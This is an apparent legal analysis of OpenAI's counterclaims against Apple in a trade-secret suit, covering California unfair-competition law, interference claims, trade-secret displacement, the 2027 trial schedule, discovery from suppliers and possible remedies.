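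Rivos's "playbook" argument suggests another approach, which is to challenge Apple's lawsuits as a series. The Ninth Circuit asks whether a company filed such a series as a policy, without regard to the merits, to harass someone. In *USS-POSCO v. Contra Costa County Building Trades Council* (1994), the court found no such policy where unions had succeeded in more than half of 29 proceedings. Apple has brought far fewer cases, against Williams, Rivos and OpenAI, over seven years. It dropped one, but settled another on terms that let it recover information.

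OpenAI could also argue that Apple misled the court. It has accused Apple of presenting a misleading timeline, according to The Next Web. Deliberate misrepresentations can remove the protection if they are serious enough to deprive the whole case of legitimacy. A dispute about who failed to answer an email in February would not be serious enough if the evidence about the files was sound.

Relying on the lawsuit carries a further risk. California lets a defendant ask the judge to strike state-law claims that arise from protected petitioning, such as filing a lawsuit, and have little chance of success. A defendant who wins usually recovers legal fees. Apple could file such a motion against any counterclaim that was really about being sued.

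OpenAI can reduce that risk by basing its claims on the recruiting clause, the confidentiality terms and any access to personal accounts, none of which is petitioning. It could still use the lawsuit as evidence, though it could not recover damages for it. The Supreme Court noted in *Pennington* that a judge may admit protected petitioning to show the purpose of other conduct. For example, if an Apple email linked the timing of the lawsuit to a plan to keep engineers from leaving, OpenAI could use the email to explain why Apple wrote its contracts as it did.

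## What does the charge of unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices add?

The charge may let OpenAI sue over conduct that it could not challenge under other laws. For example, if Apple broke a law that protects its employees, OpenAI could try to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), provided the breach cost OpenAI money. The UCL also covers some conduct that falls short of an antitrust violation. The charge adds little on fraud, because the press has not reported any false statement by Apple that misled a supplier, an employee or OpenAI.

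The UCL prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", so a claimant needs to prove only one of the three. OpenAI is probably relying on this statute, but no outlet says which ground it uses. Faisal quotes OpenAI as accusing Apple of seeking "to compete unfairly by any means available". OpenAI will need a more specific accusation in court, because "unfair" has a narrow legal meaning when one competitor sues another.

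### Borrowing from other laws

A practice is unlawful under the UCL if it breaks another law, and almost any federal, state or local law counts. If OpenAI cannot prove that Apple broke the other law, this part of its claim fails too.

A UCL claim can rest on another law even if that law gives OpenAI no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let bank customers use the UCL to enforce federal disclosure rules, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under those rules.

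The UCL charge could help OpenAI most with Apple's employment terms. The statute that makes employers liable for void restrictions lets workers sue but does not mention competitors, who could sue under the UCL instead. In *Dowell v. Biosense Webster*, where the new employer was a party, the appeals court held that using void restrictions also violated the UCL. If Judge Davila finds Apple's one-year ban on recruiting former colleagues void, OpenAI would have a good argument that the ban is also an unlawful practice.

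OpenAI would find it harder to identify a law that Apple's exit procedures break. Pritchard says many teams habitually keep work files in personal Apple accounts, which is bad practice but not necessarily illegal. Opening a former employee's account would be more serious, but the obvious federal law, the Stored Communications Act, may not help OpenAI. It forbids unauthorised access to stored messages but largely exempts the service provider, which for iCloud is Apple. OpenAI might have a stronger claim under California's computer-access law if it could show that Apple took or used an employee's data without permission.

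OpenAI could base its UCL claim about the suppliers on the rule against interfering with contracts. The Ninth Circuit allowed this in *CRST Van Expedited v. Werner Enterprises* (2007), in which one trucking company accused another of hiring drivers who were still under contract. But OpenAI would still have to prove every element of interference, so the UCL would add little on the facts.

To win its interference claim over work that was only planned, OpenAI must show an independently wrongful act, and a UCL violation might serve as one. But if the only UCL violation was the interference itself, the argument would be circular, because each claim would depend on the other. OpenAI would need to prove that Apple broke another law or that the pressure was unfair in the UCL's sense.

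On the reported facts, the employment claim rests on clearer law than the supplier claim, because a California court can hold a contract term void without deciding whether Apple threatened anyone.

The supplier claim is also difficult because many of the factories may be abroad. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that the UCL did not cover unpaid overtime for work that out-of-state employees did outside California. If an Apple executive in Cupertino threatened a factory in China, OpenAI could argue that both the threat and its own loss occurred in California. That argument would be weaker if a purchasing manager in China had acted alone.

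### What is unfair between competitors?

The leading case is *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999). Los Angeles Cellular held one of two licences to provide mobile-phone service in the Los Angeles area. It sold phones below cost to attract subscribers and made its money on their calls. Cel-Tech sold phones but not service, so it could not recover its losses the same way if it matched those prices. It sued, arguing in part that the practice was unfair.

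Lower courts had been asking whether a practice was immoral or oppressive, or whether it did more harm than good. The California Supreme Court thought those tests too vague for businesses that need to know how hard they may compete. It held that, when a company sues a direct competitor, conduct is unfair only if it:

- threatens an incipient violation of an antitrust law, meaning one that is beginning to develop;
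- violates the policy or spirit of an antitrust law because its effects are comparable to a violation; or
- otherwise significantly threatens or harms competition.

OpenAI has not yet sold a device, but it can hardly avoid this test by denying that it competes with Apple, because it says its products threaten Apple's business.

Losing some suppliers would not be enough by itself. The court in *Cel-Tech* repeated the antitrust principle that harm to a competitor is different from harm to competition. Suppose Apple's threats drove away two of OpenAI's suppliers, and their replacements charged 5% more for each speaker. OpenAI would make less money, but people could still buy its speaker, or one from Amazon or Google. Suppose instead that OpenAI could not replace the suppliers for 18 months, and Apple used that time to bring out a similar device. Apple would then have gained a lead by keeping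 a new product from customers, which is much closer to what *Cel-Tech* requires.

The press reports are closer to the first case. One supplier allegedly dropped planned work and another moved production to the night shift, but no outlet reports that OpenAI postponed a product as a result. OpenAI does not have to wait until Apple has shut it out, because a serious threat to competition can be enough. It would still have to explain why these particular suppliers mattered so much.

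OpenAI's best precedent is *Epic Games v. Apple*, which Apple lost in part. Epic, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple over its App Store rules, including one that stopped apps from directing users to other ways to pay. After a trial in 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's antitrust claims but held that this rule was unfair under the UCL. The Ninth Circuit upheld both results in 2023 and explained that failing to prove an antitrust claim does not automatically defeat a UCL claim about the same conduct.

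*Epic* shows that OpenAI could win on unfairness without proving a full antitrust case, but not that it could do so with little evidence about the market. Gonzalez Rogers had heard weeks of testimony about how people buy apps and what Apple's rules prevented them from learning. The App Store rule was also written and covered developers generally, while OpenAI alleges private pressure on a few companies it has not publicly named.

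Apple would probably cite *Chavez v. Whirlpool* (2001) in reply. In that case, a California appeals court held that conduct the antitrust laws permit is not unfair under the UCL just because a claimant says it restrains competition. Whirlpool had a policy of refusing to supply dealers who sold below its chosen price, which the court treated as a lawful choice of whom to deal with. Apple could describe a threat to move its orders the same way.

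OpenAI would have to show that Apple did more than choose its own suppliers. Evidence that a factory had promised Apple to turn OpenAI away would help, because the law gives such an agreement less protection than a company's decision about its own purchases. The distinction may depend on the wording of a few emails. An email saying only that Apple was moving its order would favour Apple. If Apple instead offered to keep its order with a factory that promised to drop OpenAI, that would help OpenAI's case, though OpenAI would still need to prove the harm to competition.

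The employment allegations might fit the test better if Apple's practices affect the whole market for hardware engineers. According to Inquisitr, OpenAI accuses Apple of trying to intimidate people who are considering jobs at other technology companies, not only at OpenAI. If fear of a lawsuit stopped engineers from applying to Apple's competitors, the engineers would lose job offers and those companies would find it harder to develop products, which would harm competition and not just one employer.

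OpenAI could also argue that section 16600 expresses an antitrust policy, because California places it in the part of its business code on preserving competition, next to the state's main antitrust law. Apple would answer that *Cel-Tech* requires a significant threat to competition, and that about 400 people moving to a single company is poor evidence of one. OpenAI would need evidence from several companies, such as a general fall in accepted job offers.

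### Who was deceived?

A business practice is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public. This is in some ways easier to prove than ordinary fraud, because the claimant does not have to show that the defendant meant to deceive. But the claimant still has to identify something deceptive, such as a false or misleading statement, or silence about a fact that the defendant had a duty to disclose.

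The reports on OpenAI's filing do not identify any deceptive statement by Apple to suppliers. A threat can be coercive without being deceptive. If Apple told a factory, "Stop working with OpenAI or lose the next order", and meant it, the factory would not have been deceived. It would have been deceptive to tell the factory falsely that a court had banned it from making OpenAI's device, but nobody has reported that OpenAI alleges this.

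OpenAI could argue that the alleged trap for departing employees was deceptive. If Apple told staff they could safely keep work files in personal accounts while planning to use those files against them, that assurance could have been misleading. But the quoted parts of the filing include no such assurance, and Apple's employees, not OpenAI, would have relied on it.

The employee who went back to Apple is the only reported example in which OpenAI itself may have been deceived. If he joined to steal documents, as OpenAI now suspects, and lied about his reasons, OpenAI relied on the lie when it hired him, paid him and showed him its plans. But OpenAI would have to connect Apple to the lie, and a false answer in one job interview is unlikely to deceive the public. This theory also depends on trade secret theft, which raises a separate problem under California law.

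In *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), a class action about cigarette advertising, the California Supreme Court held that the people bringing a UCL claim based on misrepresentation must have relied on the misrepresentation themselves. The court did not have to decide how this rule applies to a company that loses business because a competitor deceived someone else.

Federal judges disagree about whether a company can bring a UCL fraud claim when a competitor deceived customers rather than the company itself. In *L.A. Taxi Cooperative v. Uber* (2015), taxi companies said they had lost business because Uber's safety advertising misled passengers. A judge in the Northern District of California dismissed their UCL fraud claim because the companies had not relied on the advertising themselves. In *Allergan v. Imprimis* (2017), a judge in southern California accepted that a drug company could rely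 on the deception of a competitor's customers.

The stricter view is more common, and it fits somewhat with a law that requires the claimant's loss to result from the deception. Its weakness is that a competitor will almost never believe the false advertisement that takes away its sales. Taxi companies could lose fares because passengers did not know how Uber worked, even though the companies did. Under the strict view, OpenAI could not base a claim of fraudulent practices on any lies Apple told suppliers, even if OpenAI lost a factory as a result, but it could still argue that the lies were unlawful or unfair.

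OpenAI also has to meet a stricter pleading rule. Rule 9(b) of the federal rules requires anyone alleging fraud to describe the circumstances "with particularity", which the Ninth Circuit interprets as the who, what, when, where and how. In *Kearns v. Ford Motor* (2009), it applied the rule to a UCL claim by a man who said Ford had misled him about the quality of its certified used cars. He lost because he didn't specify which advertisements or sales materials he had seen, when he saw them, or what they said.

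An allegation that Apple misled unnamed suppliers about OpenAI would probably fail for the same reason. OpenAI would need to identify the supplier, the Apple employee and the false statement, although it could ask to file the names under seal. OpenAI also has a reason not to describe the whole employment arrangement as one fraudulent scheme. If it does, Apple can ask the judge to apply Rule 9(b) to all of it, including parts that OpenAI could have pleaded more simply as unfair.

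### What has OpenAI itself lost?

Even if Apple broke the UCL, OpenAI cannot sue on behalf of everyone Apple harmed. California voters changed the law in 2004 so that a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice it is suing over. The legislature and voters left broader enforcement to public prosecutors.

Under *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), a small economic loss may be enough to sue. Kwikset had labelled locks "Made in U.S.A." although they contained foreign parts or had been partly made abroad. Buyers said they would not have bought the locks if they had known. The California Supreme Court held that the buyers had lost money, even though the locks worked. Its other examples of economic loss included paying more than the claimant otherwise would have and having to make an unnecessary transaction.

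The night shift fits those examples well. If a factory charged OpenAI more because Apple had forced it to move production, the extra charge is lost money, which OpenAI could prove with two invoices. The supplier that dropped planned work may also have cost OpenAI money, particularly if OpenAI had paid for tooling that it could not use elsewhere, but moving a meeting probably cost it nothing.

A competitor can sue over such practices without having bought anything from the defendant. In *Law Offices of Mathew Higbee v. Expungement Assistance Services* (2013), a lawyer who helped people clear their criminal records sued a company that he said was practising law without a licence. He claimed to have lost business, cut his prices and spent more on advertising. A California appeals court let the case continue. OpenAI could similarly claim lost business and extra costs without showing that it paid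 Apple.

The employment claims are harder to fit under this rule. An engineer who stays at Apple out of fear has lost an opportunity, but OpenAI still has to show what money it lost because she stayed. Fees for an outside recruiter would count if the recruiting ban had made them necessary. If Apple read a former employee's private messages, the invasion of privacy would be the employee's injury, and OpenAI could sue over it only if OpenAI had also lost money.

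It would be risky for OpenAI to rely on the money it has spent defending itself against Apple's lawsuit as its lost money. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that staff time an organisation had diverted to oppose an insurer's policy could count as lost money. The doctors' association had spent that time advising its members and dealing with the policy's effects, not preparing to sue, and the court required the costs to be independent of the UCL case. OpenAI could therefore use the cost of finding another factory more easily than the cost of its lawyers.

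*Kwikset* also established that a loss can be enough to let a plaintiff sue even if the UCL does not let the judge order the defendant to repay it. This matters because OpenAI may have paid the extra night-shift costs to a supplier rather than to Apple.

### When trade-secret law displaces the claim

California's trade-secret statute preserves contract claims and civil claims that are not based on misappropriation. Courts have inferred from this that the statute displaces most other civil claims based on the same facts as a misappropriation claim.

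In *K.C. Multimedia v. Bank of America Technology & Operations* (2009), a software company said a former worker had taken its confidential technology to a bank. Besides trade-secret theft, it alleged breach of confidence, interference with contract and unfair competition. A California appeals court held that the state's trade-secret statute displaced the other three claims because they rested on the same alleged taking.

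OpenAI's accusation about the returning employee is in the same position. OpenAI can pursue the alleged theft of more than 100 files under federal trade-secret law, but Apple can object if OpenAI also calls it an unfair practice under the UCL. Suing only under the federal statute would probably not prevent that objection, because the statute leaves state law in place, including the California rule that displaces overlapping claims.

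OpenAI may not be able to avoid displacement by arguing that some of the files were confidential but not trade secrets. Courts have disagreed about this, but many federal judges in California apply displacement to confidential information in general. Judge Lucy Koh did so in *SunPower v. SolarCity* (2012), a San Jose case about solar-company employees who allegedly copied files before joining a competitor. She thought a company should not be able to use another claim to get protection that the trade-secret statute denies it.

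The supplier allegations would be more likely to survive if OpenAI kept them separate from the files. A threat to cancel a factory's orders can harm OpenAI whether or not Apple learns any secret, and moving production to the night shift doesn't involve misappropriation. Apple's alleged demand for details of OpenAI's projects is more vulnerable because it concerns confidential information. Apple's alleged practice of keeping workers off its products is less vulnerable than that demand, though Apple may have used confidential information to identify the workers. OpenAI could argue that excluding them caused the harm, however Apple learned their names.

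Displacement should be a smaller problem for the employment claim. The recruiting ban restrains former employees whether or not anyone takes OpenAI's information. The alleged trap also doesn't depend on taking OpenAI's information, since it concerns Apple's files and the employees' accounts. OpenAI could weaken this argument if it presented Apple's treatment of employees and the theft of OpenAI's files as parts of one scheme to obtain OpenAI's secrets.

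Apple avoided the problem in its own complaint because California's statute does not displace federal trade-secret claims or contract claims. It did not add a UCL claim over the files it says OpenAI took. It may have left that claim out because of displacement, or because it thought it did not need one.

### OpenAI's earlier counterclaims against Musk

OpenAI had used the UCL in a counterclaim before. In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company over its plans to change its nonprofit structure. On 9 April 2025 OpenAI countersued Musk and his company xAI, alleging unfair competition and interference with prospective economic advantage. That case was in the same federal district where Apple later sued OpenAI.

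Both claims concerned an offer by investors led by Musk to buy the nonprofit's assets for $97.375 billion. Musk's lawyer announced it to the media on 10 February 2025. OpenAI (2025) called the offer a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising and reorganisation. It said the offer gave no evidence of available financing and that the price had no apparent basis except a joke about Musk's favourite science-fiction series.

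OpenAI did not use the unlawful ground. It argued that the bid was unfair because it threatened to reduce competition in AI, and borrowed the phrase "incipient violation" from *Cel-Tech*. It argued that the bid was fraudulent because it misled the public into thinking that Musk wanted to buy the assets. It claimed to have lost the money it spent on advisers and the time its employees spent responding.

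The interference claim then relied on the UCL claim. OpenAI said the bid had disrupted its relationships with investors, employees and customers, and that the unfair and fraudulent practice was the independently wrongful act. This argument avoided circularity because OpenAI did not need the interference claim to explain why the bid broke the UCL. It could make the same kind of argument against Apple if it can show that the pressure on suppliers meets the test in *Cel-Tech*.

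Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers, who had also decided *Epic*, to dismiss the counterclaims. He argued that they attacked protected speech and petitioning, and that the reasoning behind the fraudulent ground was "circular" and did not meet the pleading standard, according to Mealey's *Musk* (2025). In May 2025, the judge had already found that some of Musk's own fraud allegations in the case met the "heightened pleading standards" of Rule 9(b), Courthouse News reported.

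On 12 August 2025, she refused to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims and called them "sufficient", according to The Hill's *Judge rejects Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims*. *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition* (Swift, 2025) reported that both the UCL claim and the interference claim survived. Her ruling is encouraging for OpenAI, but it does not bind Davila and decided only whether the allegations could go forward.

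OpenAI could identify the alleged deception much more easily in Musk's case, because it could give the speaker, date, audience and price and explain what it thought was false about the offer. It has no comparable public announcement by Apple to suppliers. Its theory that Musk misled the public also does not settle the disagreement over reliance, because OpenAI said it had always regarded the bid as a sham. The press accounts of the ruling do not report how the judge dealt with that point.

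Her decision on the litigation privilege is more useful against Apple. The privilege did not protect Musk's statements to the media because they were too far removed from his arguments in court, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). A purchasing manager's threat to a factory would be at least as far removed. A lawyer's letter to a former employee would be much closer to the case, and Apple could argue, as the plaintiff did in *Apex.AI Inc. v. Langmead* (2024), that the counterclaims are futile because they target privileged communications.

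In the Musk case, OpenAI accused him of filing legal claims to harass it but was careful to base its UCL claim on his bid. It cited the legal claims as evidence that he would do something similar again. It could treat Apple's lawsuit the same way.

The case has not shown whether OpenAI's theory was right. The trial that began in April 2026 covered only three of Musk's claims, and on 18 May the jury found that he had brought them too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict immediately. The other claims and the counterclaims were still unresolved, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, and it is unclear what has happened to them since. Davila, too, could try one side's claims before the other's, so OpenAI's counterclaims may not be decided at the July 2027 trial.

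## What would OpenAI have to prove, and what could it win?

OpenAI would have to prove that Apple broke the law and that OpenAI lost money as a result. If it succeeded, it could win damages on the interference claims. On the UCL claim, it could win a court order against Apple, but probably no money. OpenAI has to work quickly, because the two sides must finish gathering factual evidence by 12 March 2027, only 15 weeks after OpenAI filed the counterclaims.

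### The timetable

Judge Davila set the schedule on 28 October, according to Mendes (2026), in *Apple and OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit now has an official trial date*. The fullest list of dates is in an Arabic-language report by الشاذلي (2026), in *قاضٍ أمريكي يحدد 19 يوليو 2027 موعدًا لمحاكمة أبل وأوبن إيه آي*. The main ones still to come are:

- 5 February 2027: both sides must have handed over most of their documents;
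- 12 March: the gathering of factual evidence ends;
- 28 April: the gathering of expert evidence ends;
- 5 May: requests to decide claims without a trial are due;
- 10 June: Davila hears those requests;
- 19 July: the trial begins.

The schedule may also explain why both companies filed when they did. The last day to amend claims or add parties was 30 November. OpenAI filed its counterclaims three days earlier, and Apple asked to expand its list of trade secrets on the deadline. The deadline gave OpenAI an ordinary reason to file in late November, though Apple calls the counterclaims a distraction.

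By default, Apple has until 18 December to respond to OpenAI's counterclaims. That deadline could change if Davila lets Apple expand its complaint, because OpenAI would have to answer the new version and would normally repeat its counterclaims in that answer.

A motion to dismiss could take months to resolve. OpenAI filed its own motion on 5 August, and the hearing date was 1 October, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Asks Court to Dismiss Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Prejudice* (2026). Davila had not ruled by mid-October. At the same pace, a motion that Apple filed on 18 December would reach a hearing in mid-February, and the ruling might come after 12 March. Such a motion does not automatically pause the exchange of evidence, so OpenAI may have to collect proof for claims that Davila later dismisses.

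### What the counterclaims must contain

Two Supreme Court decisions set the test for a motion to dismiss. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of secretly agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. Their complaint relied mainly on the companies having stayed out. The court held that a complaint must allege enough facts to make a claim "plausible on its face", and that this one did not, because each company had its own reasons to stay out.

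*Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) extended the test to all federal civil cases. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man whom the US government detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001, claimed senior officials had approved harsh treatment of detainees because of their religion and nationality. The court set aside his bare conclusions about the officials' motives and found that the facts he alleged did not plausibly support them.

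Under this test, Davila would give little weight to a phrase such as "coercing and threatening" and would look for the facts behind it. A night shift and a dropped plan have possible innocent explanations, as the telephone companies' behaviour did. Apple argued in August that a claim survives if both sides' explanations are plausible, a rule the Ninth Circuit had accepted in *Starr v. Baca* (2011). OpenAI could make the same argument. But two years after *Starr*, the same court held in *In re Century Aluminum* that investors whose facts fitted a lawful explanation equally well also needed something that tended to rule that explanation out.

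It would probably be enough for a supplier to state that it dropped OpenAI because an Apple manager threatened its orders. It would help if this happened before Apple sued in July. OpenAI doesn't need all the evidence yet, because the Ninth Circuit lets a claimant allege facts "on information and belief" when the other side holds the proof, as long as the claimant has some basis for the belief.

A contract giving Apple a factory's daytime capacity would not easily defeat the claims at this stage, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally considers only the claims and the documents they rely on. Apple objected on similar grounds in August, when it accused OpenAI of using "improper extrinsic evidence", according to MacRumors' *Apple Fires Back at OpenAI's Bid to Toss Trade Secrets Suit* (2026).

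### How xAI's case against OpenAI failed

Claims about hiring failed this test in a recent case in the same federal district, to OpenAI's benefit. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, accusing it of poaching engineers and encouraging them to bring confidential information. The complaint centred on a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's amended complaint in February 2026 but let xAI revise it. xAI added an allegation that OpenAI had encouraged a new employee to discuss his previous work. Lin dismissed the claims again on 15 June, this time without letting xAI revise them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, she found that the complaint rested on speculation and at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. She reportedly thought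 xAI had tried to present ordinary Silicon Valley hiring as a conspiracy. In July xAI gave notice of an appeal, and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees.

The ruling does not bind Davila, but its reasoning would help Apple most against the claim about the employee who returned. OpenAI says he presented its hardware plans to senior Apple staff, and Faisal adds that the employee allegedly did so "at Apple's request". That detail could be decisive, because a company that asks for such a presentation, and knows or has reason to know that the plans are secret, is not receiving information passively.

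Apple could use the same reasoning against the allegation of a trap for departing employees. It could say that OpenAI is calling ordinary, untidy resignations a plan, and quote OpenAI's own arguments against xAI.

The supplier claim is different because it concerns Apple's own alleged conduct. If OpenAI can describe one threat to a factory in detail, Davila would not have to infer Apple's involvement from the behaviour of people it hired.

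### The evidence that would decide each claim

At trial OpenAI would have to show that its account is more likely true than not. For interference with contract, the most important documents would be the supply contract and Apple's messages to the supplier. The contract would show whether the supplier was free to leave, and the messages might show whether Apple knew about the contract and threatened the supplier over it. OpenAI would also need testimony or internal records from the supplier to show why the supplier acted as it did.

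If the work was only planned, OpenAI could use price quotations, tooling orders and draft schedules to show that a contract was likely. It would also need evidence of an independently wrongful act. That evidence could be a secrecy agreement with the factory and an Apple email demanding details the agreement covered.

A UCL claim that the pressure was unfair would also need evidence about the market. An economist could identify the factories able to make OpenAI's devices and estimate how long OpenAI would need to replace the one it lost. The main expert reports are due on 31 March.

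For the employment claims, OpenAI would need Apple's exit checklists, its rules on personal accounts and the agreements Apple employees signed. It would also need access records to establish whether and when anyone at Apple opened former employees' accounts. OpenAI could also question a representative Apple chose to testify for the company. Davila has already let Apple use this procedure against OpenAI.

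Evidence of Apple's motives may be harder to get. Apple can generally withhold confidential discussions with its lawyers about whom to sue, and those discussions may be the best record of whether it wanted to frighten its engineers. Messages between managers are less likely to be protected.

Davila's order of 13 October suggests how precise OpenAI's requests should be. He gave Apple early access to OpenAI's interview guides and to messages Liu and Peng had exchanged on the LINE app since January. He refused Apple's early request for all documents about OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). He thought such requests belonged in the ordinary exchange of evidence.

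The ordinary rules allow more, but requests must still be proportionate. OpenAI would be more likely to get all messages mentioning OpenAI between Apple and one supplier than all of Apple's purchasing records. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins handles disputes over evidence, according to iGeeksBlog's *Apple’s OpenAI trade-secret lawsuit gets a new district judge*.

To prove how much losing a supplier cost it, OpenAI would have to give Apple's lawyers its prices, production plans and contracts for unreleased devices. Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating* (2026) noted that the exchange of evidence could force two very secretive companies to reveal how they develop hardware.

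### Why suppliers may not want to testify

A supplier that confirms OpenAI's account risks losing its Apple orders, so its managers may say they moved OpenAI's work for scheduling reasons even if Apple threatened them.

A subpoena can make cooperation easier because the supplier can tell Apple that it had no choice. It also helps OpenAI get records from the time of the decision, which a frightened witness cannot change. Threatening a witness to influence testimony in a federal case is a crime, but a supplier might struggle to prove that Apple had quietly reduced an order for that purpose.

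Confidentiality orders offer suppliers some further protection. The San Jose court's district has a model order for trade-secret cases that lets a company restrict its most sensitive documents to outside lawyers and a few other approved people. Under such an order, Apple's purchasing managers would not see a supplier's internal emails about them. The protection weakens as the trial approaches, because Apple needs to know which supplier it allegedly threatened to defend itself, and judges require compelling reasons to keep trial evidence from the public.

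Documents held by factories abroad would be harder to get. A US subpoena generally cannot compel a foreign company with no American presence, and a subpoena to an American subsidiary may not cover its parent's files. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), the Ninth Circuit refused to make an American accounting firm produce documents held by its Swiss affiliate, because the firm had no legal right to obtain them.

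To get evidence from a factory in China, OpenAI would normally have to send a request under the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on gathering evidence abroad. Chinese authorities would have to approve it, which can take a year or more. The evidence would probably arrive after 12 March, and perhaps after the trial.

Apple's own records are therefore OpenAI's best source. Apple has to produce relevant messages in its possession wherever the factory is, and OpenAI can question the American managers who sent them. A threat made by telephone, or in a chat that nobody saved, would be much harder to prove. OpenAI could ask Davila for more time, but it would have to show it had been diligent, and Apple would ask why OpenAI had waited until November to make these claims.

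### What the court could award

OpenAI's demands are not known. Inquisitr reported on 27 November that it was unclear what damages or other remedies the company wanted, and the Reuters account that Claims Journal published three days later mentions none.

A company that proves interference can recover its extra costs and lost profits. Extra costs would be easier for OpenAI to prove, because it has never sold a device and has no sales record to estimate profits from. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small dental-implant company claimed between $220 million and $1.2 billion in lost profits. Its expert assumed the company would have become an industry leader. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the expert's testimony as speculative. A forecast that OpenAI's speaker would have sold as well as the iPhone would face the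 same objection.

A jury can add punitive damages for interference, but only if OpenAI proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. OpenAI would also have to connect that conduct to someone at Apple senior enough to set company policy. A threat by a junior buyer would not be enough unless a senior manager had authorised or approved it.

The UCL's remedies are much more limited. A private claimant can get an injunction or restitution, which is an order to return money or property taken from the claimant, but not damages. The California Supreme Court applied this limit in *Korea Supply*, on facts close to OpenAI's supplier claim. Korea Supply represented a company bidding to sell radar equipment to South Korea, and expected a commission of more than $30 million. Korea Supply alleged that a competitor had won the contract through bribes and sexual favours.

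Korea Supply asked for the competitor's profits under the UCL. The court refused because the money had never belonged to Korea Supply, which had only hoped to earn a commission. But the court let Korea Supply pursue damages for interference with prospective economic advantage.

Federal courts also limit restitution. In *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020), a buyer of a joint-health drink dropped her claim for damages shortly before trial and sought $32 million in restitution, partly under the UCL. The Ninth Circuit held that she could not have restitution in federal court without showing that damages would be inadequate, which she could not do because she had asked for the same amount in damages. *Sonner* is less of an obstacle to an injunction, since compensation for past conduct does not stop a company from repeating it.

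An injunction could still be valuable. Davila could bar Apple from making its orders depend on a factory's refusal to work with OpenAI, or from enforcing its one-year ban on recruiting former colleagues. If Apple disobeyed, the court could hold it in contempt, as Judge Gonzalez Rogers did in April 2025 when Apple violated the injunction that Epic had won under the UCL in *Epic Games v. Apple*.

An order after a trial in July 2027 may come too late for OpenAI's first products, which Faisal notes could be on sale by then. OpenAI could ask for a preliminary injunction, but the press has not reported that it has. To get one, it would have to show that it was likely to win and likely to suffer harm that money could not repair. A precise estimate of its losses would help it get damages but could make such harm harder to prove.

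### A hypothetical $30 million loss

In a hypothetical case, a factory agrees to make speakers for OpenAI, then withdraws because Apple threatens to cancel its own orders. OpenAI spends $10 million on new tooling and hires another factory that charges $20 million more over two years. OpenAI has lost $30 million, but Apple has received nothing from OpenAI.

| Claim | What OpenAI must show | Money | Possible court order |
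|---|---|---|---|
| Interference with contract | Apple disrupted a contract the factory was not free to end | Up to $30 million | Apple must not disrupt the contract again |
| Interference with prospective economic advantage | Apple disrupted likely business through an independently wrongful act | Up to $30 million | Apple must not repeat the wrongful act |
| UCL | Apple's practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent | None | Apple must stop the practice |
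| Section 16600 | A contract term unlawfully restrained the factory | None | The term is void |

OpenAI would get no money under the UCL because it paid the extra $30 million to the new factory and the toolmaker, so Apple has none of it to give back. Even if the delay to OpenAI's speaker had brought Apple $50 million in extra sales, that money would have come from Apple's customers. The restitution claim would therefore fail under *Korea Supply* before Davila needed to consider *Sonner*.

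OpenAI could recover the $30 million only once, even if it won on both types of interference. If the first factory would have raised its price by $8 million anyway, OpenAI could recover only the $22 million that Apple's threat caused. If the contract was at-will and Apple did nothing independently wrongful, OpenAI would recover nothing for interference.

A successful federal antitrust claim would triple the damages to $90 million, but no outlet reports that OpenAI has made one.

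### Would winning weaken Apple's case?

Winning the supplier claim would leave most of Apple's case against OpenAI intact. Apple could have threatened a factory while OpenAI was using Apple's schematics, and a jury could find both companies liable. If the jury awarded Apple $80 million and OpenAI $30 million, for example, the court could subtract one award from the other, so OpenAI would pay $50 million.

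The employment evidence could do more damage. If Apple encouraged staff to keep confidential files in personal accounts and did little to recover them, a jury might decide that it protected the files too poorly for them to count as trade secrets. OpenAI can make that argument even if Davila dismisses every counterclaim about employees.

It would not rebut Apple's forensic evidence that Liu used one of its files after he left. According to Bot Mutiny, the defendants' expert found no evidence that Liu had used such a file with any AI platform, but Liu could have used it in other software.

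Misconduct by Apple might also count against its request for an injunction, because a court can refuse one to a company that has acted wrongfully in the same matter. OpenAI could raise this defence if Apple improperly read Liu's private messages to build its case, but probably not if Apple threatened a factory over an unrelated speaker part.

Proof that a shared supplier had copied Apple's metal finish for OpenAI would weaken OpenAI's claim that Apple pressured suppliers.

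The counterclaims could also help OpenAI in a settlement, since Apple might pay or concede something to avoid showing a jury its messages to suppliers. The lead lawyers must meet on 1 June 2027 to discuss settling, though TecStudio's *Juiz marca para julho de 2027 julgamento do processo da Apple* (2026) notes that this is a routine step and does not mean a deal is near. Similar cases have often settled. JURIST cites Apple's settlement with Rivos and the 2018 settlement between Uber and the self-driving car company Waymo, reached a few days into their trial.
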